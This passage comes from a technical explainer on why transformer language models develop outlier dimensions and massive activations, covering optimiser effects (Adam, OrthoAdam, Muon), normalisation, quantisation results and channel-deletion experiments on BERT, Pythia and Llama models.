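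This shows that Adam can favour the coordinate axes, but not how it produces outliers. In the example above, Adam's step is less concentrated on one axis than the gradient is. He et al. broke down the growth of kurtosis by powers of the learning rate and found that the smaller, higher-order terms drive it. They leave a full mathematical theory to future work.

### The elimination of other causes

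In 2023, Elhage and colleagues identified the Adam optimizer as the cause by ruling out the alternatives. To test for a privileged basis, they measured the ordinary (not excess) kurtosis across each token's channels and averaged it over many tokens. If everything the model represents points in a random direction, the kurtosis should be 3, because a random direction can be generated by rescaling a vector of Gaussian coordinates, and a sum of Gaussian vectors is also Gaussian. A higher value implies a privileged basis, but a value of 3 doesn't rule one out. In the 200-million-parameter model, the kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same vectors.

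A model without LayerNorm's mean subtraction and per-channel gains performed as well as the original, and its values were, if anything, more heavy-tailed. This suggests that these operations don't cause the large values, although they were the obvious candidates because both depend on the axes.

The other suspect was floating-point arithmetic, which loses precision when it adds numbers of very different sizes. A model might benefit from keeping large and small quantities in separate channels. The rotation of a finished model had already shown that rounding makes almost no difference when the model runs, but rounding could still matter during training. So Elhage and colleagues trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the blocks and the residual stream:

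- With one rotation shared by all blocks, kurtosis in the stream was almost exactly 3. The vectors that the blocks received, after the rotation back, had outliers much like the original model's.
- With a different rotation at every read and write, kurtosis in the stream was again about 3, and the blocks' inputs were only slightly heavy-tailed.

The outliers in the shared-rotation model were on the axes in which the model stores its weights, which are also the axes Adam works in. Results from the model with separate rotations suggest that no single block is responsible. Outliers become large only when many blocks share the same axes, so that their small biases toward particular axes add up.

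Both rotated models reached essentially the same loss as the original. A transformer therefore doesn't need large values on coordinate axes to predict text well, and a claim that a particular channel is essential for storage can only apply to individual trained models. Elhage and colleagues still called their conclusion provisional, because their process of elimination could have missed a mechanism they hadn't identified.

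### Training without Adam

A more direct test is to change only the optimiser. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Attention to Activation*, using a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model with a single normalisation gain and no biases. In the table, RMSProp divides by the square root of the average squared gradient, as Adam does, but doesn't average the gradient itself.

| Optimiser | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest value |
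|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432.0 |
| RMSProp | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302.2 |
| SGD with momentum | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| SGD without momentum | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |

SGD learns slowly, so Kaul and colleagues trained those two models eight times as long. The model in the last row is weak evidence because it is much worse and might have developed outliers later in training. The model trained using SGD with momentum is a better comparison because it reached a lower perplexity than the Adam model and still had almost no outliers.

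The same contrast appears in a model with only 12 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple synthetic children's stories. Excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian, rises above 100 under Adam and stays near 0 under SGD with momentum. Both versions reach the same loss, though SGD needs about 16 times as many steps.

### Softmax-1 and OrthoAdam

SGD is too slow for large models, so Kaul and colleagues designed OrthoAdam to keep Adam's speed without its dependence on the axes. OrthoAdam multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's averages and step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. The model itself is unchanged. When trained with OrthoAdam instead of Adam, the model in the table above had a kurtosis of 3.0 and a perplexity of 26.8.

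They combined it with softmax-1, a version of softmax whose weights need not sum to one. It adds 1 to the denominator:

$$\text{softmax-1}(x_i)=\frac{\exp(x_i)}{1+\sum_j \exp(x_j)}.$$

Softmax-1 adds 1 to the denominator of softmax, which has the same effect as adding a token whose score is always zero, because $\exp(0)=1$. If the scores of all the real tokens are very negative, the head can give almost no weight to any of them. In a test with two otherwise identical GPT-2 models, the first token received 46% of all attention with ordinary softmax and 4% with softmax-1.

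Removing this dominance did not remove the outliers. The table gives kurtosis in two models of 130 million parameters, separately for the first token and for all later ones:

| Softmax | Optimiser | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, later tokens | Llama 2, first token | Llama 2, later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Adam | 514.9 | 141.5 | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Softmax-1 | Adam | 175.4 | 144.2 | 208.2 | 181.2 |
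| Ordinary | OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| Softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | 10.1 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

In GPT-2, softmax-1 removes the first token's excess activation but has no effect on later tokens, while OrthoAdam removes most of the outliers on later tokens but has little effect on the first. This matches the distinction between massive activations and outlier dimensions. Kaul and colleagues conclude that first-token dominance and outliers are unrelated problems.

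In Llama 2, however, OrthoAdam has no effect without softmax-1, so the two can't be entirely independent. In GPT-2 with ordinary softmax, the first token's kurtosis is 446, which means that a few channels still dominate it even though the optimiser no longer works in the model's own axes. Something other than Adam must single out those channels. The evidence that Adam is the cause is therefore strong for outlier dimensions and weaker for massive activations.

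With both changes, models became much easier to compress. Kaul and colleagues rounded only the weights, to 4 bits. Outlier activations matter even when only the weights are rounded, because the largest weights act on the outlier channels.

| Model | Standard, full precision | Standard, 4-bit | Both changes, full precision | Both changes, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 130M | 22.89 | 679.9 | 22.78 | 24.0 |
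| GPT-2, 350M | 16.37 | 118,507.1 | 16.31 | 17.1 |
| GPT-2, 1.4B | 13.44 | 3,577.7 | 13.33 | 13.6 |
| Llama 2, 130M | 17.39 | 21.5 | 17.31 | 19.7 |

Kurtosis in the largest model fell from 1,656.5 to 3.1 on the first token and from 351.9 to 3.0 on the others. But high kurtosis doesn't always come with a large rise in perplexity. The standard Llama 2 model has higher kurtosis on later tokens than the GPT-2 model of the same size, yet its perplexity worsens by only about 4 points.

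For the first token of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the changes made the vector shorter as well as less aligned with particular channels. A kurtosis of 3 doesn't establish this by itself, because it could also result from spreading the same long vector over all the channels. But the token's largest value averaged about 56,800 across layers in the standard model and 182 in the modified one. A vector of length 56,800 must have an entry of at least 568 even if it is spread over 10,000 channels, far more than a model of this size uses.

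### Why some direction grows large

Adam's gradient rescaling may also explain part of why these values grow so large. Suppose lengthening a token's vector lowers the loss, but by less and less as the vector grows. Under gradient descent, the steps shrink with the gradient, so growth slows. Adam instead scales each step by $\hat m/\sqrt{\hat v}$, where $\hat m$ and $\hat v$ are running averages of the gradient and its square. If the gradient shrinks gradually, $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ shrink together, so their ratio stays near 1 in magnitude and the steps stay about as large as the learning rate.

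In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers of one to three layers on a toy task with 64 tokens, in which the model usually predicts the next token from the current one but sometimes has to copy the previous one. The length of the first token's vector grew linearly during training, and they found the same in OLMo, an open 7-billion-parameter model. When they replaced Adam with SGD in the toy model, the first token's vector was no longer unusually long. They attribute the pressure for a longer vector to attention sinks.

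The same arithmetic may explain why weight decay made a difference in the Cohere models of Ahmadian and colleagues. In AdamW, each step moves a weight by about $\eta$ at most, and weight decay pulls it back by $\eta\lambda|\theta|$. The two balance when $|\theta|$ is about $1/\lambda$, so a decay of 0.1 limits weights to roughly 10, and 0.001 limits them to roughly 1,000. Few weights get near these limits, but strong decay restrains the ones that would otherwise keep growing. The benefit of the bf16 number format has no equally simple explanation. The rotation experiments are evidence against rounding as the cause of the alignment, but they didn't compare number formats.

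He and colleagues found a formula that separates size from alignment rather neatly. Let $X$ hold the vectors of $n$ tokens with $d$ channels, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. With their version of kurtosis,

$$n^2 d\,\mathrm{Kurt}(X)+\sum_{i\neq j}\big(X^\top X\big)_{ij}^2=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}\big(XX^\top\big)_{\alpha\beta}^2.$$

The right-hand side sums the squared dot products between tokens. It is large when all tokens point in similar directions, and rotating the axes doesn't change it. The left-hand side splits the same total between kurtosis and correlations among channels, and the split depends on the axes. If every token has the vector $(\sqrt d,0,\dots,0)$, the total is $n^2d^2$ and kurtosis is $d$. If every token has $(1,1,\dots,1)$, the total is the same but kurtosis is 1.

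High similarity between tokens allows a large outlier but doesn't require one. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the layer with the highest kurtosis (which peaked above 1,000) also had the highest average similarity between tokens (which peaked above 0.8). This correlation is weak evidence about cause, because a channel that is large on every token is enough to make all tokens look similar.

### Whether normalisation matters after all

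He and colleagues also report that removing normalisation greatly reduces outliers, which seems to contradict the 2023 finding that normalisation wasn't the cause. Their Outlier Protected block drops the normalisation before the attention and feed-forward blocks and compensates in two main ways. It multiplies each block's update by a factor $\beta$ of about one over the square root of the number of layers, so that the residual stream doesn't grow too fast. It also normalises queries and keys, or limits attention scores in some other way, because otherwise heads can end up attending to only a single token and training becomes unstable.

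At 1.2 billion parameters, the new and standard blocks both reached a perplexity of 13.9, but kurtosis was up to four orders of magnitude lower with the new block. In 7-billion-parameter models trained for a short run, average kurtosis exceeded 600 with the standard block and peaked below 10 with the new one.

Elhage and colleagues removed the parts of LayerNorm that depend on the axes but kept the rescaling of each vector to a fixed length. The comparison of normalisation types by He and colleagues agrees with the result from Elhage and colleagues, and kurtosis was highest with a type that had no learned gains. He and colleagues found a difference only when they removed the rescaling as well. Rescaling treats all directions alike, so it can't align values with a particular axis, but it can affect how large a shared direction becomes. On this reading, the two groups' results are consistent,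 with normalisation contributing to the size of the outliers and Adam to their alignment with the axes.

The 2023 experiment could have missed an effect of the per-channel gains. If Adam and the gains can each produce alignment on their own, removing the gains while keeping Adam will make the gains appear harmless. Kaul and colleagues ran the opposite test, changing the normalisation while keeping OrthoAdam and softmax-1. Kurtosis was 3.0 with a single gain, 188.4 with LayerNorm and 380.9 with an RMSNorm that had one gain per channel. This supports an older observation in *Outlier Suppression* (2022) that LayerNorm's gains amplify outliers. The gains were not the cause in the model Elhage and colleagues trained without them, but they can be a cause in other models.

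### Optimisers that treat a matrix as a whole

Some optimisers use the structure of the whole gradient matrix instead of Adam's weight-by-weight rescaling. Shampoo and SOAP rotate the gradient into axes computed from recent gradients. SOAP then runs AdamW in those axes and rotates the step back, much as OrthoAdam does with random axes. Both Shampoo and SOAP add computation, but they learned faster per step than AdamW in the experiments of He and colleagues.

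He et al. tested SOAP on OPT-125m, a small model design from Meta, and rounded weights and activations to 8 bits after training. The runs below used the same learning rate and no dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training).

| Block | Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | AdamW | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Standard | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
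| Outlier Protected | AdamW | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| Outlier Protected | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

The paper's headline comparison sets the last row against a standard model with default settings, which went from 16.00 to 63.4 when rounded to 8 bits. That baseline also had dropout and a lower learning rate, and its 8-bit result varied by about 50 points between repeated roundings, so the table is the fairer test. In the table, either change alone prevents most of the damage. SOAP kept kurtosis low in the standard block even though that block has per-channel gains, so gains evidently don't always bring outliers back.

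Smaller changes to Adam also reduce outliers. A lower learning rate did so in every block that He and colleagues tried, as did a larger $\epsilon$. Raising $\epsilon$ makes the denominator in Adam's step nearly constant for weights with small gradients, which brings the step closer to plain gradient descent. In the standard 7-billion-parameter model, raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ brought peak kurtosis below 10 but slowed learning considerably. In OPT-125m it reduced kurtosis only from 61.4 to 43.6, and the 8-bit perplexity got worse.

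Muon is the method of this kind that developers have used to train large models. It decomposes the averaged gradient matrix as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the strength of each direction, and uses $UV^\top$ as the step, which makes all the strengths equal. Rotating the axes rotates the step but doesn't otherwise change it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose developers adopted Muon. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that developers typically still use Adam for embeddings and biases.

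That remaining use of Adam affects the outliers. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and 1,575 with Muon when Adam still trained the embeddings. Using Muon for the embeddings too reduced it to 361. It fell to 0.04 only when they kept Adam for the embeddings but added a learned matrix to spread the embeddings' values across channels and gave each normalisation layer a single gain. With only one of these two changes, it was 67 in one run and 703 in the other. Because the residual stream is a running sum, outliers that start in the embeddings pass to every later layer, whichever optimiser trains the other weights.

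In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) found mixed evidence that matrix-wise optimisers reduce outliers. They trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with up to six optimisers and compared the ratio of the largest to the median value. Muon had the lowest ratio, as expected, but Shampoo had the highest. This ranking may not apply to the whole network, because they measured the ratio at the input to the last layer, and He and colleagues found that the most extreme outliers rarely occur that late.

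Small outliers did not protect the Muon models from rounding. When Vlassis and colleagues rounded weights and activations to 4 bits in 1.5-billion-parameter models with the same loss, average accuracy on three tests was 63.9% for Shampoo, 62.5% for AdamW and 47.8% for Muon. They attribute this to the way errors accumulate from layer to layer, which measuring outliers in one place doesn't capture. Damage from rounding is therefore a poor measure of outliers. Raising the learning rate increased the outlier ratio for every optimiser they tested.

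## What do models lose when outlier dimensions are removed?

Outlier dimensions may begin as a by-product of Adam, but a trained model can still depend on them. Researchers usually test this by setting a channel to zero and measuring how much worse the model gets.

### Forty-eight parameters out of 110 million

Kovaleva and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind on BERT and its relatives. Each layer of BERT ends with a LayerNorm, which multiplies each rescaled channel by its gain and then adds a learned bias. Setting both to zero makes the channel zero for every token. BERT-base has 12 layers, so deleting one channel from every layer means zeroing 24 parameters. Deleting both of its outlier dimensions, 308 and 381, means zeroing 48 of about 110 million.

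The table gives the models' loss on their original training task, which was to guess hidden words in a text. For the control, Kovaleva and colleagues deleted the same number of randomly chosen ordinary channels and averaged the results over 1,000 draws.

| Model | Parameters zeroed | Loss, intact | Loss, random channels deleted | Loss, outliers deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 16 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
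| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 144 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 72 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa | 48 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

RoBERTa, Meta's retrained version of BERT, degrades most, with its perplexity rising from about 7 to about 2,600. In a passage about the film *Ghostbusters*, the intact model correctly predicted "acclaim" for the masked word after "to critical". Without its outlier dimensions, it predicted a comma instead and also garbled words that were not masked.

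The damage depends on removing the same channel across layers, not just on removing large parameters. In BERT-base, zeroing the same channel in layer after layer raised the loss to 4.53, while zeroing the 24 largest LayerNorm biases and their gains, wherever they were, raised it only to 3.42. GPT-2 was more robust to losing one channel, which raised its loss from 3.0 to 3.2, but deleting six multiplied its perplexity by more than 300.

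The two BERT-base channels also matter most for different tasks. Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and then deleted one channel at a time. Deleting channel 308 lowered the score by 23.4 points on rating how similar two sentences are, but by only 2.2 on judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Deleting channel 381 lowered the similarity score by 4.4 points and the grammar score by 22.2. One possible interpretation is that each channel stores a different kind of knowledge.

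But models lose much less when the channels are removed before fine-tuning rather than after. When Kovaleva and colleagues deleted both channels first, no task lost more than 2.9 points. Sentence similarity fell by 1.6 points, compared with 44.1 when the channels were deleted afterwards. With a little more training, the rest of the network could make up for the missing channels.

### Dependence without content

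If removing a channel damages a model, the model depends on that channel, but this doesn't prove that the channel held information about the text. Suppose a channel equals 30 on every token of every input. Its value can't distinguish one text from another, but each later weight matrix that reads the channel multiplies the 30 by fixed weights, which adds a constant offset to the matrix's output. Setting the channel to zero removes all these offsets and gives later layers inputs unlike any they had in training.

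Deleting an outlier dimension also distorts the other channels in a block's input, because normalisation shrinks them all when one channel is large. If a vector has 767 channels of magnitude 1 and one of magnitude 30, deleting the large one makes every other channel about 47% larger in the next block's input.

In the 1.3-billion-parameter softmax model that Nazari and colleagues trained, deleting the dominant channel at the inputs to attention raised perplexity from 15.66 to 448.70, while replacing it with its average raised perplexity only to 16.89. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a similar dependence in LLaDA-8B, which generates text by filling in masked tokens. One channel is large at every position, and without it the model produces repetitive loops whatever the prompt. The paper likens this channel to a constant bias. Deleting the largest channel in Llama-3.1-8B,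 a model of the same size which writes from left to right, reduced accuracy only slightly.

To show that an outlier dimension holds particular content, a researcher needs more evidence than the damage caused by removing it. The main candidates for that content have been a token's position, its frequency, and the answer to a task.

### Position

BERT and RoBERTa learn one vector for each position in the text and add it to the token's embedding before the first layer. In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) proposed that the outliers come from these vectors. In RoBERTa-base, channel 588 held the largest value in all 3.6 million token vectors they examined and in 99.8% of the positional vectors from the fourth position onwards.

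Luo and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to predict a token's position from its vector, and estimated each channel's contribution by multiplying its value by the classifier's weight. Channel 588 contributed most in every layer. This is weak evidence that the channel encodes position, because the classifier had no bias term, and a large, nearly constant channel can act as one. Every sentence has a first token but few have a fiftieth, so always favoring early positions improves the predictions even if the channel has the same value at every position. They also note that the outlier values vary little between vectors.

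Their better evidence comes from training RoBERTa-base from scratch with and without positional vectors. A single channel held the largest value in 83% of token vectors in the model with positional vectors, while no such channel appeared in the model without them. But the model without positional vectors had no access to word order and reached a perplexity of 354.0, compared with 4.3 for the other model, so it may lack outliers simply because it learned so little.

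Positional vectors can't be the general explanation. Llama models have outlier dimensions even though they encode position by rotating queries and keys, not by adding positional vectors to the residual stream. Even in RoBERTa, which does add positional vectors, Dewage and colleagues found that channel 588 stands out in the attention block's output matrix in all 12 layers. That suggests the blocks keep writing to the channel instead of only passing along what the positional vectors put there.

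Luo and colleagues also ran a deletion test but, unlike in the test on BERT's LayerNorms, they zeroed the outliers only after the model had finished its computation. They then averaged the resulting vectors for each sentence and trained a simple classifier on the averages. On the sentiment of film reviews, zeroing the outliers changed BERT's accuracy from 85.9% to 85.4% and RoBERTa's from 88.4% to 88.7%. Kovaleva and colleagues also found that disabling the outliers in BERT's last layer alone did little harm. Deletion is destructive when many layers follow, which suggests that the outliers affect how later layers compute rather than storing facts about the sentence.

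### Word frequency

In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) repeated the BERT result over five fine-tuning runs. Removing the outliers reduced accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) from 84.5% to 58.4%, while removing two random channels left it unchanged. They then ran ordinary text through BERT-base and compared the size of each outlier on a token with how common that token is in text like BERT's training data.

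The correlation with frequency was much higher for the outlier dimensions than for random channels, but it varied with depth. For channel 381, it peaked in the middle layers, and deletion also did the most harm there, in layers 4 to 6. For channel 308, it was strong in the early layers and weak in the late ones, while deletion harmed word prediction most near the end. Any single explanation for both channels has to account for why the correlation follows the damage across layers in one but runs opposite to it in the other.

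Deleting outliers might hurt BERT because its attention heads can no longer focus on two very frequent markers, one at the start of the input and one that separates sentences. Puccetti and colleagues left this hypothesis for others to test. In a plot of BERT's attention weights, with a column for each token being read, attention sinks appear as vertical bars, usually on these markers or on punctuation. When Puccetti and colleagues deleted the outliers, the bars in the tenth layer vanished in the example they plotted. Over 1,500 passages, tokens with larger outlier values also tended to receive more attention, though the correlation turned negative in some of the first and last layers.

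Correlation leaves open whether frequency causes the outliers. Puccetti and colleagues trained three small BERT models from the same starting weights on differently prepared text, and deleted the most damaging outlier in each:

| Training text | MNLI accuracy, intact | Worst outlier deleted | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% | 12.7 |
| Separator only after every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% | 31.8 |
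| Separator after every sentence, many common words swapped for rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% | 2.4 |

The last row supports the frequency account, since flattening the word distribution nearly removed the effect of deletion. But swapping words at random also ruins the text, and the model was worse even before deletion. The middle row is harder to explain, because its text had roughly a tenth as many separators. If a very common separator drives the outliers, deletion should have hurt this model less, but it hurt far more. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this model had only one damaging outlier and relied on it more heavily. With one training run per row, it is hard to tell whether they are right.

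Puccetti and colleagues also found outliers in a Vision Transformer, which works on patches of images. Deleting two channels cut its accuracy on a 100-category test from 92.5% to 84.9%. Image patches don't come from a vocabulary of common and rare words, so word frequency can't be the whole cause of outliers. But they could not identify any outliers in two transformers with only 30 to 40 kinds of token, one trained on proteins and the other on audio.

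### Answers to a task

The most direct evidence that outlier dimensions carry content comes from *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, 2023). They fine-tuned eight small models on five yes-or-no language tasks. In each fine-tuned model, they found the channel whose value varied most from sentence to sentence. They then classified using only that channel, giving one answer when its value was above a single cut-off and the other when it was below.

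In GPT-2 this worked remarkably well. The full model judged the sentiment of film reviews correctly 91.8% of the time, and the single channel managed 91.7%. The averages over the five tasks differ a lot between models, though:

| Model | Full model | One channel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7% | 75.0% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% |

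Averages hide some of the variation between tasks and between channels. With its outlier dimensions removed, Pythia-410M still scored 91.4% on one task but dropped to 47.7% on another, below the 50% expected from random guessing. In BERT, the channel with the largest variance was often a poor classifier even when an outlier with smaller variance was an excellent one.

An outlier channel can therefore carry information about the input, since a constant could never separate two classes. But the result is less general than the paper's title suggests. Rudman and colleagues defined outliers as channels with at least five times the average variance, which excludes a channel fixed at one large value. Fine-tuning for a yes-or-no task also trains the model to push the two answers apart in its final vectors, and that difference can easily end up in a channel that already varies widely. In GPT-2, fine-tuning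 increased the variance of the outlier dimensions and reduced their mean, so they became less like constants.

### Common words in the last layer

Most of these experiments used models that are now very old. Macocco and colleagues studied eight newer ones and concentrated on the last layer, where the effect of a channel is much easier to trace. Only the output matrix reads that vector. It holds one row of weights $u_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary, and the token's score, or logit, is the dot product of that row with the final vector $c$. The score therefore splits exactly into a part from the outlier dimensions $O$ and a part from everything else:

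$$\text{logit}_t=\sum_{i\in O}c_i\,u_{ti}+\sum_{i\notin O}c_i\,u_{ti}.$$

On the same 50,000 passages that they had used to find the outlier dimensions, they checked each model's top guess for the next token with and without those channels:

| Model | Channels deleted | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, deleted | Different tokens guessed, intact | Different tokens guessed, deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
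| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

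Deleting the same number of random channels never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. When the first five models lost their outlier dimensions, they became less accurate and chose common words less often, which widened their range of guesses. Macocco and colleagues also tried keeping only the outlier dimensions. Pythia-12B then guessed "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages and "a" for another 5,015. It was right only 4.7% of the time, but keeping a similar number of random channels gave an accuracy below 0.1%.

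A made-up model with three words and two channels is enough to see how this works. Channel 1 is the outlier and always holds 10. Channel 2 depends on the context, with a value of 1 after "He looked at" and 6 after "the United". The output weights are:

| Word | Weight on channel 1 | Weight on channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.5 | 0 |
| States | 0.1 | 1 |
| river | 0 | −1 |

Multiplying and adding gives the scores:

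| Context | Channel 1 | the | States | river | Top guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He looked at | intact | 5 | 2 | −1 | the |
| He looked at | deleted | 0 | 1 | −1 | States |
| the United | intact | 5 | 7 | −6 | States |
| the United | deleted | 0 | 6 | −6 | States |

Channel 1, the outlier, adds 5 to the score of "the" in both contexts. After "the United", where "the" is wrong, channel 2 outweighs it. Deleting channel 1 therefore spoils the prediction of the common word, "the", but not of the rarer word, "States", whose probability rises from 88% to more than 99%. With only channel 1 left, the model would predict "the" every time. Channel 1 has the same value in both contexts, so it carries no information about the context, even though deleting it causes an error.

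The outlier dimensions raise the score of "the" even when the model predicts another word. Macocco and colleagues tested this with words that a model predicts equally often with and without its outliers, such as "States" in Pythia-12B. When Pythia-12B predicted "States", the outlier dimensions still added about 5 to the score of "the", as much as when "the" was the right word. Adding 5 multiplies a word's odds by nearly 150, but the other 5,084 dimensions together raised the score of "States" by even more. The same pattern held for the other models in which the outliers had a clear effect.

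Calling these channels "constant" simplifies slightly, because many of their values correlate somewhat with the frequency of the word the model predicts next, and so vary with context. But they push predictions towards common words in every context, and the remaining channels adjust the prediction to the context.

The finding also seems to contradict the earlier work on BERT, where deleting outliers made the model guess common words more often. Macocco and colleagues point to differences in the type of model and the way outliers were identified. Where the channels were deleted seems at least as important. Puccetti and colleagues deleted them in every layer, which damages the model's use of context and leaves it with little to go on except which words are common. Deleting them in the last layer leaves the processing of context intact and removes the push towards common words. One paper also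 uses "frequency" to mean how common the word being read is, while the other uses it to mean how common the word being predicted is.

Three of the eight models don't fit the pattern. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the outlier dimensions' contributions to a word's score sum to roughly zero, and deleting these dimensions hardly matters. In StableLM-12B, deleting them does great damage but makes the predictions less varied, which nobody has explained. OPT and Gemma still favor common words about as strongly as Pythia does, so a model can have this preference without encoding it in outlier dimensions. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) treats this preference as a direction in the final vector, which need not line up with any single dimension.

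Pythia's training checkpoints show that the model favoured common words before it developed many outlier dimensions. At step 500, Pythia-12B had one outlier dimension in its last layer but already predicted "the", "and" and "of" far too often, and its predictions included only 667 different tokens. Outlier dimensions became numerous around steps 3,000 to 4,000. Removing them reduced accuracy by 0.4 points at step 4,000, 3.3 at step 16,000 and 8.7 at the end of training. Macocco and colleagues interpret this as specialisation, in which a few dimensions gradually took over the bias towards common words and left the others free to respond to context.

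## How does a layer give a few tokens massive activations?

Outlier dimensions can build up from small contributions by many blocks, but massive activations usually appear in one or two steps. Sun and colleagues located those steps in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* by comparing each block's output with the residual stream at the same depth. Certain early feed-forward blocks strongly amplify any vector that points in a particular direction. The first token's vector nearly always points that way, apparently because the token can attend only to itself.

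### How the values appear and disappear

Sun and colleagues number attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so layer 1 contains blocks 1 and 2, and every even-numbered block is a feed-forward block. They call the blocks that write the extreme values step-up blocks and the blocks that remove those values step-down blocks.

| Model | Blocks in total | Step-up | Step-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
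| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block of layer 2 (block 4) produces the massive activations. The middle blocks also add to the affected channels, but their contributions are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the running total barely changes. Block 62 then adds values of about the same size as block 4's but with the opposite sign, which returns the total to the normal range. Attention blocks can also cancel massive activations, as blocks 55 and 79 in the table do.

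*Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang, 2025) attributes the sudden decay to negative eigenvalues of a layer. Roughly, if a block turns a vector $v$ into $-v$, adding that output to the residual stream cancels $v$.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that massive activations appear on the first token again in the last two layers, but doesn't explain why. The cancelling step may also explain this, because Qwen3 8B's step-down blocks are in exactly those two layers, and a block can only cancel a massive activation by producing another one.

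### The feed-forward block as an amplifier

A feed-forward block multiplies two numbers that both depend on its input, which allows it to produce very large values. Let $h$ be the normalised vector that enters the block. Each entry of the block's intermediate vector is a neuron. For neuron $i$, let $g_i$ and $u_i$ be the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and let $w_{ki}$ be the weight in $W_{\text{down}}$ that connects the neuron to channel $k$. The block's output in that channel is

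$$y_k=\sum_i w_{ki}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot h)\,(u_i\cdot h).$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged (5 becomes 4.97) and brings large negative ones close to zero (−5 becomes −0.03). For spike tokens in Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that the whole gate vector kept nearly the same direction and much of its length when it passed through SiLU. The derivation therefore replaces SiLU with the identity:

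1. Each term becomes $w_{ki}(g_i\cdot h)(u_i\cdot h)$, so $y_k\approx h^\top U_k h$ with $U_k=\sum_i w_{ki}\,g_iu_i^\top$. This is a quadratic form, and doubling $h$ would quadruple it.
2. Since $h^\top U_k h$ equals $h^\top U_k^\top h$, the symmetric matrix $S_k=\tfrac12(U_k+U_k^\top)$ gives the same output.
3. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that it only stretches or flips. Writing $s_m$ for the unit eigenvectors and $\lambda_m$ for their stretching factors, the eigenvalues, gives $y_k\approx\sum_m\lambda_m(s_m\cdot h)^2$.
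4. In the channels with massive activations, one eigenvalue $\lambda$ is far larger than the others. With $s$ as its eigenvector, only one term matters: $y_k\approx\lambda(s\cdot h)^2$.
5. The vector $h$ has length $\sqrt d$ (if the gains are multiplied into the weights) and $s$ has length 1, so $s\cdot h=\sqrt d\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them.

The result is

$$y_k\approx\lambda\, d\cos^2\theta.$$

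The last line of the derivation printed in the paper is $\lambda\sqrt d\cos\theta$, which can't be right, because it leaves out the square from the line before. The difference is large. With 4,096 channels, an invented eigenvalue of 0.6 and a cosine of 0.9, the correct formula gives 1,991 and the printed one gives 35. The correct formula also drops off quickly as the angle widens:

| Cosine of the angle to $s$ | Output |
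|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,991 |
| 0.5 | 614 |
| 0.05 | 6 |
| 0.016, typical of a random direction | 0.6 |

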